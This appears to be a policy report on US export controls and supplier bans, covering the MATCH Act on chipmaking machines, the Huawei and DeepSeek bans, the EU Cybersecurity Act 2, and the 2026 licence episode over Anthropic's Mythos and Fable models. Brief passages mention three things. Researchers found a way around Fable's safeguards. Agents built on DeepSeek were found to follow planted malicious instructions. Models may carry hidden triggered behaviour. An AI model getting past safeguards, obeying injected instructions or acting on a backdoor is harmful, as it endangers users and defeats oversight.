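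On 2 December, appearing with President Macron in Paris, Jetten called the restrictions "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). Two days later he announced that the cabinet would write to Congress as well. He considered the bill unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, and said Europe must be able to decide its own economic future (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026).

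Sovereignty and money are both reasons to oppose the MATCH Act, so it is hard to tell how much each matters. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), or about three-quarters of its 2024 sales to China. It earned 27% of its 2025 revenue in China and about 16% in the United States, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

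But the sovereignty objection reflects more than ASML's interests. The Dutch accepted an expensive restriction in 2023 when they could present it as their own decision, and added two more machines in 2024. CSIS attributes allied wariness partly to the US making its demand through legislation instead of negotiation, and also points to the Nexperia affair.

Dutch and Japanese law is also an obstacle. CSIS thinks both countries would need onerous legislation before they could agree to new joint controls on DUV machines. That seems overstated for the machines, since both governments have used existing powers to add items to their control lists, but it is fair for the ban on supplying named factories, which neither has a general power to impose. The House bill accepts "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect", so a Dutch minister could quietly refuse every application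 to export a listed machine to China without changing the country-neutral rule. The minister could not do that for an unlisted pump or a visit by an engineer.

### The European Commission, Japan and South Korea

On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state media report that cites Politico. Šefčovič offered closer coordination on an equal footing. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) suggests that the Commission is also preparing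 for a harsher response.

Šefčovič added that the EU's controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". This does not answer the supporters' argument, which is mostly about sales and repairs that European law allows. Germany's support is easier to explain, because Zeiss makes ASML's optics and Trumpf its lasers, and the replacement House text directs officials to consider controlling both as components in their own right. Zeiss has warned of a disproportionate burden on European high-tech companies.

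Japan would face the same deadline as the Netherlands, but its interests differ. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies, so the fairness argument applies to it more than to ASML. Its Chinese customers can also turn to domestic suppliers for many etching and deposition tools, so a ban would lose Japan more business for the same damage to China. But Japan also depends on the United States for its defence and worries about Chinese military power nearby. The Japanese government could therefore either oppose the bill or accept a negotiated version. It has been tightening its own export control list since 2023.

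South Korea has the least to lose from the extension of American jurisdiction, because its toolmakers never received the exemption that Dutch and Japanese companies have. The memory factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China could keep buying equipment, since all three texts exempt existing foreign-owned plants. Plants built later would not be exempt. Korean chipmakers might gain, because CXMT and YMTC, their main Chinese competitors, are among the companies the bill is meant to hold back.

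### American chips for China

While Congress asks allies to refuse Chinese buyers, the Trump administration has been relaxing its own controls on the chips those machines make. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay under the US performance threshold, would require a licence. It reversed course in July, and in August it agreed to license the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with 25% going to the US government. The next month BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for chips of that class with case-by-case review, with conditions including a cap on volume.

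Under the control lists' scoring system, the H20 rates about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800, against a US threshold of 4,800. In nine months, the US government went from restricting a chip at half the threshold to permitting one at more than three times it. Beijing has at times discouraged its companies from buying these chips, so sales may have changed less than the policy did.

Treating chips and chipmaking machines differently has a coherent defence. A machine produces chips for years, while a chip helps only its buyer, and the United States can stop selling more at any time. Lutnick argued in 2025 that selling Chinese developers some American chips would keep them dependent on American technology. On that view, selling H200s while withholding lithography machines is a consistent policy. The spring 2026 orders against shipments to Hua Hong fit that policy too.

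The policy is still hard to sell in The Hague. American companies, and now the American treasury, earn money from China's demand for computing power, while the Netherlands would give up billions to limit that computing power. The MATCH Act does not address this, because it covers equipment and leaves the president free to allow chip sales. It restores American controls within 60 days of a finding that an ally has weakened its rules, but gives the ally nothing if the United States weakens its chip controls.

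The contradiction is partly a disagreement between the president and members of Congress, though allies still have to deal with both. Many of the bill's supporters in Congress also want tighter controls on chips, and a statute would bind a president they do not trust to hold firm.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States has tried something similar before. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The main target was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, even where they had already signed contracts.

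The allies defied Reagan's ban. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid companies to comply, and France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American firm, to deliver its compressors. In response, the Commerce Department cut off several European companies from American goods. In September a court in The Hague ruled that Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, had to supply seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union, because American law did not excuse it from its contract. Reagan lifted the ban in November, announcing that the allies had agreed to coordinate more closely on trade with the Soviet bloc. The pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

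The European complaint then resembled the Dutch one now. Reagan had ended the US embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so American farmers were selling to a country that European engineers were supposed to boycott.

The precedent suggests that a threat of this kind can fail when allied governments order their companies to disobey. It is less clear that those governments would give such an order today. The foreign direct product rule has applied to European and Asian companies for years, and they have generally obeyed it, and their governments have not told them not to. ASML cannot build its machines without American components. Companies might also ignore such an order. In 2018 the EU used its blocking statute, a 1996 law against foreign sanctions, to forbid European companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran, but large companies such as Total left Iran anyway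 because they valued the American market more.

If the bill passes, the most plausible outcome is still a settlement like that of November 1982, in which the allies tighten some controls and the United States drops its claim. Reagan could end that dispute with an announcement because he had imposed the ban himself, but under the MATCH Act a president could lawfully lift the controls on an ally only after it had adopted equivalent ones. Sjoerdsma's request that the administration not enforce the act may be more realistic than it sounds, since Trump left the 2024 law requiring the sale of TikTok unenforced for about a year.

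## Bans on Chinese suppliers: from Huawei to DeepSeek

Supplier bans restrict what a country may buy from China, whereas the MATCH Act covers what allied companies may sell there. The United States was not always the first to adopt such bans. Australia excluded Huawei from private 5G networks before the United States had a comparable rule. In February 2025, Australia barred the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from federal government systems, more than seventeen months before the United States gave its civilian agencies a similar order.

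### Who moved first on Huawei

Governments worried more about what the Chinese state could make Huawei do than about anything the company had already done. A company that supplies a phone network also supplies its software updates for years, and Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services. No government has published conclusive proof that Huawei used 5G equipment to spy for China.

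| Date | Government | Decision | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2018 | United States | Section 889 stops federal agencies buying Huawei and ZTE equipment | None for private networks |
| 23 August 2018 | Australia | Excludes both companies from 5G networks | None needed, as 5G was not yet built |
| November 2018 | New Zealand | Rejects an operator's plan to use Huawei for 5G | None |
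| 10 December 2018 | Japan | Ministries agree to weigh security risks when buying IT | None |
| 28 January 2020 | Britain | Bars Huawei from the core of 5G networks and caps it at 35% elsewhere | Three years to meet the cap |
| 14 July 2020 | Britain | Bans new Huawei 5G purchases after December 2020 | End of 2027 |
| October 2020 | Sweden | Excludes Huawei and ZTE from 5G | January 2025 |
| May 2022 | Canada | Announces the exclusion of both from 5G and 4G | June 2024 for 5G, end of 2027 for 4G |
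| July 2024 | Germany | Agrees a partial removal with its operators | End of 2026 and end of 2029 |

Section 889 restricts US government purchasing. Its first part, which took effect in August 2019, stops agencies buying the equipment. The second, which took effect a year later, stops them signing contracts with any company that uses it in an important part of its systems, even if the contract has nothing to do with telecoms. A European manufacturer that wants work from the Pentagon therefore has to check its own office network. But the law did not stop an American phone company buying Huawei equipment with its own money. The government dealt with private networks mainly through subsidies. It barred the use of federal telecoms funds to buy Huawei equipment, then paid small operators to replace what they had. Congress provided $1.9 billion for this in 2020 and about $3 billion more in December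 2024, because the first sum covered well under half the cost.

Australia's decision went further than Section 889, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier. The government told operators that they might fail in their legal duty to protect their networks if they used vendors likely to face "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law". It named no company, but Huawei announced that officials had told it it was excluded.

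Ten days is too short for Australia to have copied the American law. Reuters reported in 2019, after interviewing Western officials, that most of the influence had gone from Australia to the United States. In early 2018, Australian cyber spies tested how much damage they could do with access to the equipment inside a 5G network. The results alarmed them, and they warned Washington. Australia had also already kept Huawei out of its national broadband network in 2012. This looks like learning, but it happened between intelligence agencies that share secrets, so outsiders cannot check what they learned.

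Japan's decision shows more signs of American influence, because US officials were lobbying allies about Huawei that autumn, but its form was Japan's own. The ministries' agreement named no company and covered only their own purchases, starting in April 2019. The big mobile operators then kept Chinese equipment out of their 5G networks, though no law required them to.

### Why Britain changed its mind in six months

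The allies agreed that Huawei was a risk but disagreed about whether operators could contain that risk. A mobile network has a core, which routes traffic and holds customer data, and an access network of masts and antennas. Australian officials argued that 5G moves sensitive functions out of the core towards the masts, so a vendor that is dangerous in the core is also dangerous in the access network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought the core and the access network could still be kept separate. It also feared that excluding Huawei would leave operators dependent on just two large suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia.

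Britain was confident in its January 2020 decision because the NCSC knew Huawei's equipment well. Under an unusual arrangement, a centre in Banbury that Huawei paid for and British intelligence oversaw had examined the company's products and source code since 2010. The centre's findings about Huawei's engineering were unflattering, but they gave the NCSC this knowledge.

On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad, to chips that Huawei designed. The British assessment changed in steps as a result.

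1. Huawei designed many of its own chips with American software, and TSMC in Taiwan made them with American machines.
2. Under the new rule TSMC needed an American licence to deliver those chips, and could not expect to get one.
3. Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around other chips, from whatever suppliers it could still use.
4. The NCSC would then be judging unfamiliar products, made through a supply chain under severe strain. It concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk.

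On 14 July the government banned new purchases. In August, BIS extended the rule to chips that Huawei bought ready-made from other companies, which closed the remaining route.

The technical argument is sound for new equipment but weaker for the removal deadline, because the equipment already on British masts contained chips made before the rule. Spare parts and updates would eventually have raised the same problem, but that doesn't obviously require operators to remove everything by 2027. Politics explains the deadline better. Thirty-eight Conservative MPs had voted against their own government in March to demand an end date for Huawei, Washington had been pressing for a full ban for more than a year, and relations with Beijing were worsening over Hong Kong.

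American pressure mattered, but indirectly. Lobbying had failed in January, but the product rule succeeded in July because it made Huawei a worse supplier, without demanding anything of Britain. The rule also allowed a government that wanted to reverse course to do so on its own experts' advice, without appearing to give in.

### What removal has cost

The British government estimated that its two decisions of 2020 would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The ban became legally binding only in October 2022, when ministers issued directions to 35 operators under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. Operators that disobey can be fined up to 10% of turnover, or £100,000 a day.

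Operators are complying, but late. Ministers moved the deadline for removing Huawei from network cores from January to December 2023, and BT missed the new date as well, although only a small part of its traffic still ran on Huawei equipment. The final deadline is about thirteen months away. Operators may keep their Huawei 2G, 3G and 4G equipment after that.

Sweden's exclusion of Huawei hurt the Swedish company Ericsson, whose share of a large 5G contract from the state operator China Mobile then fell from about 11% to 2%. China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, but Australia's Huawei ban was also on the list of fourteen grievances that the Chinese embassy gave to Australian journalists that November.

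### Germany's partial removal

In January 2020, one day after Britain announced its 35% cap, the EU published its 5G Security Toolbox, a set of voluntary recommendations that included restricting high-risk suppliers. By June 2023 the European Commission counted ten member states that had restricted such suppliers, although most of the rest had the legal power to do so or were preparing it. In 2025 Spain was still using Huawei equipment to store recordings of court-ordered wiretaps.

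Germany had the most to remove, since by one industry estimate Huawei supplied more than half of its 5G access network. In 2021 it gave its interior ministry the power to ban components, but it preferred to negotiate. In July 2024 Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace the Chinese software that manages their masts and the links between them, though they can keep the antennas.

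The deadline for 5G cores falls this month, but it was never very demanding because the operators had bought most of their cores from other suppliers. The 2029 deadline matters more. It reflects a view close to Britain's in January 2020, that a network can safely contain Huawei hardware if someone else controls it. An Australian official would object that the antennas also run Huawei's software.

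### The EU's attempt at a binding rule

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the voluntary approach with a regulation, the Cybersecurity Act 2. In *The spotlight on suppliers* (2026), Charalambous and Michael, two commentators in Cyprus, call it the natural next step from the toolbox.

Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, the Commission or any three member states could ask for an EU-wide assessment of a supply chain's key assets and the threats to them. The Commission could then designate a foreign country as a source of risk. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) explains that the Commission could then restrict components from any supplier established in that country, or owned or controlled from it, in sectors including energy, transport and cloud computing.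 A company with its executive management there would count as controlled from there. Mobile operators would have three years to remove high-risk suppliers from key assets such as the core network.

Member states liked the proposal's general aim but disliked its rules on high-risk suppliers. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, records that several governments formally reserved their position on how the EU would identify these suppliers. Several also asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal had the right legal basis. The Commission had based it on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which covers harmonising the single market, while national security remains each state's own responsibility. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) adds that the phase-out could make companies in all critical sectors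 remove equipment they had bought lawfully. At a debate on 9 June, several telecoms ministers said the supplier rules were still the most sensitive part of the text, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*.

EU governments also wanted a more flexible timetable. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* cites a draft that would base the deadline on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

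In September the chief executives of 17 telecoms operators, including Orange, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, warned that the rules could cost the sector up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). The figure is an upper limit from companies that would have to pay it. It comes to almost €90 for each person in the EU, compared with about £30 a head for Britain's £2 billion. Some of the difference could be because Britain let its operators keep older equipment and gave them seven years instead of three.

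In June, China asked the EU at the World Trade Organization to delete or substantially amend the passages on countries of concern and high-risk suppliers, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). After the operators' letter, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the EU could lose more than €360 billion over five years. Global Times' *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026) reports the figure without explaining where it comes from.

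In late November the member states gave up the power to designate countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026), citing Politico, attributes this to fear of Chinese economic retaliation. The EU could still ban or remove individual companies' equipment, and its officials would weigh risks from foreign countries in broader assessments of each sector. The text is not yet law.

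Under the January proposal, one decision about China would have exposed Huawei, ZTE and every later Chinese supplier to restrictions. Now officials will have to make the case against each company separately, and each case will give China another chance to make threats and the company a chance to sue. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name adversaries would weaken the EU's influence. But company-by-company decisions rest on evidence about a particular supplier, which would probably make them easier to defend in a European court.

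### DeepSeek and the bans of 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, and within days its free app was the most downloaded in several countries. According to its privacy policy, the company stored users' data in China. Governments reacted much faster than they had to Huawei.

| Date in 2025 | Government | Ground | What the measure covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Italy | Privacy, under EU data protection law | DeepSeek's use of personal data from anyone in Italy |
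| 31 January | Taiwan | Information security | Government bodies, public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure |
| 4 February | Australia | Security, under the rules that protect federal systems | DeepSeek products, apps and web services on federal agencies' systems |
| Early February | South Korea | Security, decided by each ministry | Computers at the defence, trade and other ministries |
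| February | Canada | Privacy and security | Government mobile devices |
| February | Netherlands | Risk of espionage | Civil servants' work devices |
| July | Czech Republic | Security, under its cyber security law | Public administration |

Italy's order protected the widest group of people and was the only one of these orders not aimed at official use. South Korea's privacy regulator added a similar measure in mid-February, when it halted new downloads of the app, and lifted it in late April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. Japan warned its ministries about the risks but imposed no general ban, and Britain announced none.

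The Dutch government already discouraged civil servants from using apps from countries with offensive cyber programmes against the Netherlands, so DeepSeek fell under an existing category. The Australian direction instead named the company, so it does not cover Alibaba's Qwen models, even if the data would go to the same country under the same laws.

In the United States, the Navy, the Commerce Department and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices, but there was at first no ban across the federal government.

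Governments could ban DeepSeek quickly because many of them had already removed TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from official phones in 2022 and 2023. The bans also took almost no work and caused almost no disruption, since an administrator can block an app on thousands of devices in an afternoon and few civil servants depended on DeepSeek in early 2025.

### What a ban on an app leaves out

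R1 is an open-weight model. DeepSeek published the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell them. Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their clouds by the end of January 2025. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that the company did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, although its customers could run the model.

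That was a consistent position. The app sends users' questions to DeepSeek's servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine and keep their questions there. If the objection is that data flows to China, it does not apply to the downloaded model. The full R1 model fits on a single server with eight high-end Nvidia chips, which many ministries could afford.

The Czech cyber security agency's warning exempted DeepSeek's open models if the code was available for inspection and the user ran them locally with no connection to the company's servers. Most of the other bans left it unclear whether they covered such use.

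| How an official might use DeepSeek | Where the data goes | The 2025 bans | The US order of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app or website | China | Covered | Covered |
| Software that sends requests to DeepSeek's servers | China | Depends on the wording; covered in Australia | Covered |
| The weights on a ministry's own server | Nowhere | Mostly unclear; exempt in the Czech Republic | Covered, on a natural reading |
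| A commercial product built on the weights | The vendor's cloud | Mostly not covered | Covered |
| Another company's model trained on DeepSeek's answers | That company's cloud | Not covered | Unclear |

Running the model locally does not remove every risk, because some weaknesses are in the weights and come with every copy. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that the downloaded R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate. In September 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading.

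The Huawei precedent is of limited help with downloadable models such as DeepSeek's. Huawei's equipment needs spare parts, engineers and updates, which a government can cut off or make harder for the company to supply. A downloaded model keeps working without further support from its developer, and export rules cannot recall existing copies.

### The American order and the September advisory

On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove them from their systems, but it did not publish the order until October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) gives the legal basis as the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Unlike Section 889, in which Congress named the companies, that law lets a department exclude a supplier after a recommendation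 from a council of federal agencies. The order does not cover national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions.

The department's stated grounds go beyond privacy. According to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), it thought using DeepSeek could send sensitive data to China or "produce actionable intelligence", and it wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware". Model weights usually come in a file format that holds only numbers, which cannot infect a computer, but the program code that comes with a model could contain malware. A model could also have been trained to behave badly on a particular cue, which is a separate problem that a virus scanner would not find.

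The order also covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which is harder to enforce. Open Magazine's *Why the US Wants DeepSeek Off Government Systems* notes that deleting the app is only the start. Agencies also have to find out what their software vendors are running, which Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls a major tracking challenge. DeepSeek has also published smaller models that it made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers, and it is unclear how many steps removed from R1 a product must be to fall outside the order. Private companies and individuals can still use all of these models.

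On 8 September, between the signing and publication of that order, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies of distilling American systems "at an industrial scale" since late 2024. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

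Unlike the device bans, the agencies' advisory was meant to protect American models from Chinese companies. The agencies addressed it to American developers, and it banned nothing. According to Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, its most surprising recommendation was that developers subtly alter their answers, without telling the user, when they were confident a request was malicious distillation.

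China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Allies do not appear to have followed the United States. British, Australian and other allied agencies often join CISA's warnings about Chinese hacking, but only American agencies issued this advisory. As of early December 2026, no allied government seems to have published its own list of the six companies or barred all of them from official use. The advice was for companies that run frontier models, and nearly all of those are American, so even an allied government that agreed with it would have had few developers to pass it on to.

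The United States has gone further on its own. In July the Department of War (2026) told its contracting officers to treat Alibaba, one of the six, as a Chinese military company, with certain exceptions. The telecoms regulator, the FCC, banned imports of new models of Chinese drones and home internet routers. The closest European equivalent, the Cybersecurity Act 2, was becoming narrower over the same months.

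### Both waves against the four tests

A supplier ban can protect the country that adopts it even if others don't follow, so gaps in coverage do less damage than they do with export controls, where one country's sales can undo another's ban. If Spain keeps Huawei, Australia's networks are no less secure, although Huawei earns money it can spend on research and Spain becomes a riskier place to send allied secrets. The United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Japan and Sweden have largely excluded Huawei from 5G, Germany has partly excluded it, and the South Korean operator LG Uplus built much of its 5G network with Huawei equipment. The DeepSeek bans cover the phones of more governments but almost none of the private economy, where most people will use AI.

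The bans differ most in their timing. Germany reached its agreement with operators on Huawei nearly six years after Australia's decision, and the delay was expensive because the operators went on installing equipment they would later have to remove. Six of the seven governments in the DeepSeek table had acted by the end of February 2025, less than six weeks after R1's release. Their speed is weak evidence of coordination, because they were responding to the same app at the same time with a measure they had already used on TikTok, and Washington had not asked them to act.

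Bans on Huawei equipment were easier to enforce than bans on DeepSeek. A base station is a large object at a known address, so a regulator can count how many are left. Britain could set percentages and deadlines, and everyone could see when BT missed one. A ministry can show that no official phone has the DeepSeek app, but it depends on its suppliers to tell it which model runs inside a translation tool or help desk. Agencies carrying out the US order face the same problem at a much larger scale and have had little time to solve it.

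How long a ban lasts seems to depend heavily on the government's reason for it. South Korea's halt on downloads rested on privacy law and lasted about ten weeks, because DeepSeek could fix the problem by rewriting its privacy policy. Australia's two bans rest on the risk that a foreign government could give a supplier orders, which no company can remove by changing its terms of service. Those bans have outlasted Chinese trade restrictions and a change of government in Canberra. The British ban has so far survived four changes of prime minister. The EU's proposal has not been tested in the same way, because member states removed the part most likely to provoke China before any rule was adopted.

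The DeepSeek bans have also been an easy test of governments' willingness to exclude Chinese suppliers, because they cost almost nothing. Excluding Huawei was cheap in Australia in 2018, when there was no 5G network to dismantle, but expensive in Britain two years later. Chinese open-weight models are now at the early stage of the same process. The longer vendors build on them, the more software a government that later excludes them will have to find and replace.

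## US controls on frontier AI models and the allied response

The United States has tried twice to decide who outside the country may have its most capable AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups and gave eighteen allies preferential treatment. In June 2026 the Trump administration sent a letter to one company, Anthropic, that made no exception for any ally. Neither measure lasted long. The letter alarmed allied governments more than the rule had, because it took away models that their companies and cyber defenders were already using.

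### The AI Diffusion Framework

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It limited exports of the chips used to train and run AI models and, for the first time, exports of model weights. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls the framework's national quotas for computing power an unprecedented step.

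| Group | Who was in it | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Mostly no licence | Their companies could send weights to most countries without a licence |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel | National quotas | Licence needed |
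| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia and others | Near-total ban | Near-total ban |

Under the framework, a middle-group country could import chips worth 790 million points on the control lists' scoring system by the end of 2027. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the quota allowed about 50,000 of them. If each ran at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, together they would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Poland, a middle-group country, could therefore have trained a frontier model by the standards of early 2025, but only by using its whole quota for two months. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American policy.

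The weights control covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more and required a licence for every destination, according to a summary on JD Supra. BIS then exempted companies with headquarters in the United States or a favoured ally, unless they were exporting to an arms-embargoed country. It also wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which covered weights made abroad on chips that depended on American technology, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If a company in Paris and another in Warsaw had trained identical models above the threshold on Nvidia chips, both models would have come under American jurisdiction. The Paris company could have sent its weights to a data centre in Brazil without an American licence, but the Warsaw company would have needed one. BIS left out open-weight models because a licence can do little to control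 weights that anyone may download.

Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* describes the favoured group as trusted partners that BIS considered low risk. The group included South Korea and Taiwan but not Poland, Portugal or Hungary, although six weeks earlier BIS had exempted the latter three, and not the first two, from some licence requirements for chipmaking machines. BIS probably used different criteria for the two decisions. South Korea and Taiwan make the chips and memory that AI needs, so quotas on them would have disrupted American companies' supply.

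The framework put ten EU members in the favoured group and seventeen in the middle one. The European Commission immediately objected to restrictions on some of its members, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The restrictions also posed a practical problem, because a US quota on Poland but not on Germany would have conflicted with the EU's single market. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports strong criticism from other allies in the middle group.

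In May 2025, before the framework's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. The administration issued no replacement and in practice adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule. The provision on foreign-made weights was still in BIS's regulations in April 2026, but the government did not rely on it when it acted against Anthropic two months later.

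### Eighteen days in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies and agencies an early version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so they could fix their own systems. By June it had two newer models. Mythos 5 was for selected users, and Anthropic offered Fable 5, a similar model with stronger safeguards, to the public.

The Commerce Department acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, which raised fears that hostile users could use its hacking abilities. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because export law treats giving controlled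 technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone.

| Date | What the US government did | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for any foreign person's access | Nobody |
| 26 June | Exempted "certain trusted partners" for Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5: nobody |
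| 30 June | Withdrew the licence requirement for both models | Fable 5: the public worldwide, from 1 July. Mythos 5: US organisations, with some foreign partners to follow |

The partners exempted on 26 June were all American. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that they included major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. A Dutch engineer at an exempted American power company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a power company in Amsterdam could not.

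Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026), but the models came back with limits. Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards before restoring it, and MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Allied users of Mythos 5 still depended on the US government's cooperation after the licence requirement ended.

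### Is using a model an export?

When a hospital in Utrecht sends a question to Fable, the hospital gets text back, but the model stays on a server that Anthropic controls. Export law was written for goods, software and technical information that leave the country, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers anything in this exchange.

Rozenshtein argues that model weights fit the law best because they are technology that someone can copy and carry away. But Anthropic does not send its weights to customers, so a control on weights alone would have affected only employees who were neither American citizens nor permanent residents.

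The model's answers might also count as controlled technology. US regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Working code for a cyber attack might meet that definition, but help with a hospital rota would not. To justify cutting off everyone, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

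The letter treated access itself as an export, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies as the new step. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Cloud companies had relied on those opinions since, and BIS had not withdrawn them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

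Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for using the rule to require licences for every foreigner everywhere.

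Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the order because it had employees in Canada. The government withdrew the licence requirement soon afterwards, leaving a court little reason to settle the question. The government can still use the legal theory, and Mayer Brown warns that BIS could apply it to any American cloud product that finds software vulnerabilities. The firm also points to a more orderly alternative, in which BIS would publish technical thresholds in an existing holding category on its control list.

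### What the executive order on model review requires

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, ten days before the letter. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to draw up a voluntary review framework, according to Compliance Week. Developers who take part would let officials examine a model for up to 30 days before its release. Chatham House reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days and that lobbying shortened it. The framework was due by 1 August. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order disclaims any licensing scheme.

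The order therefore places duties on agencies, not developers. It does not legally require a company to submit a model for review, wait for the result or change anything the reviewers dislike.

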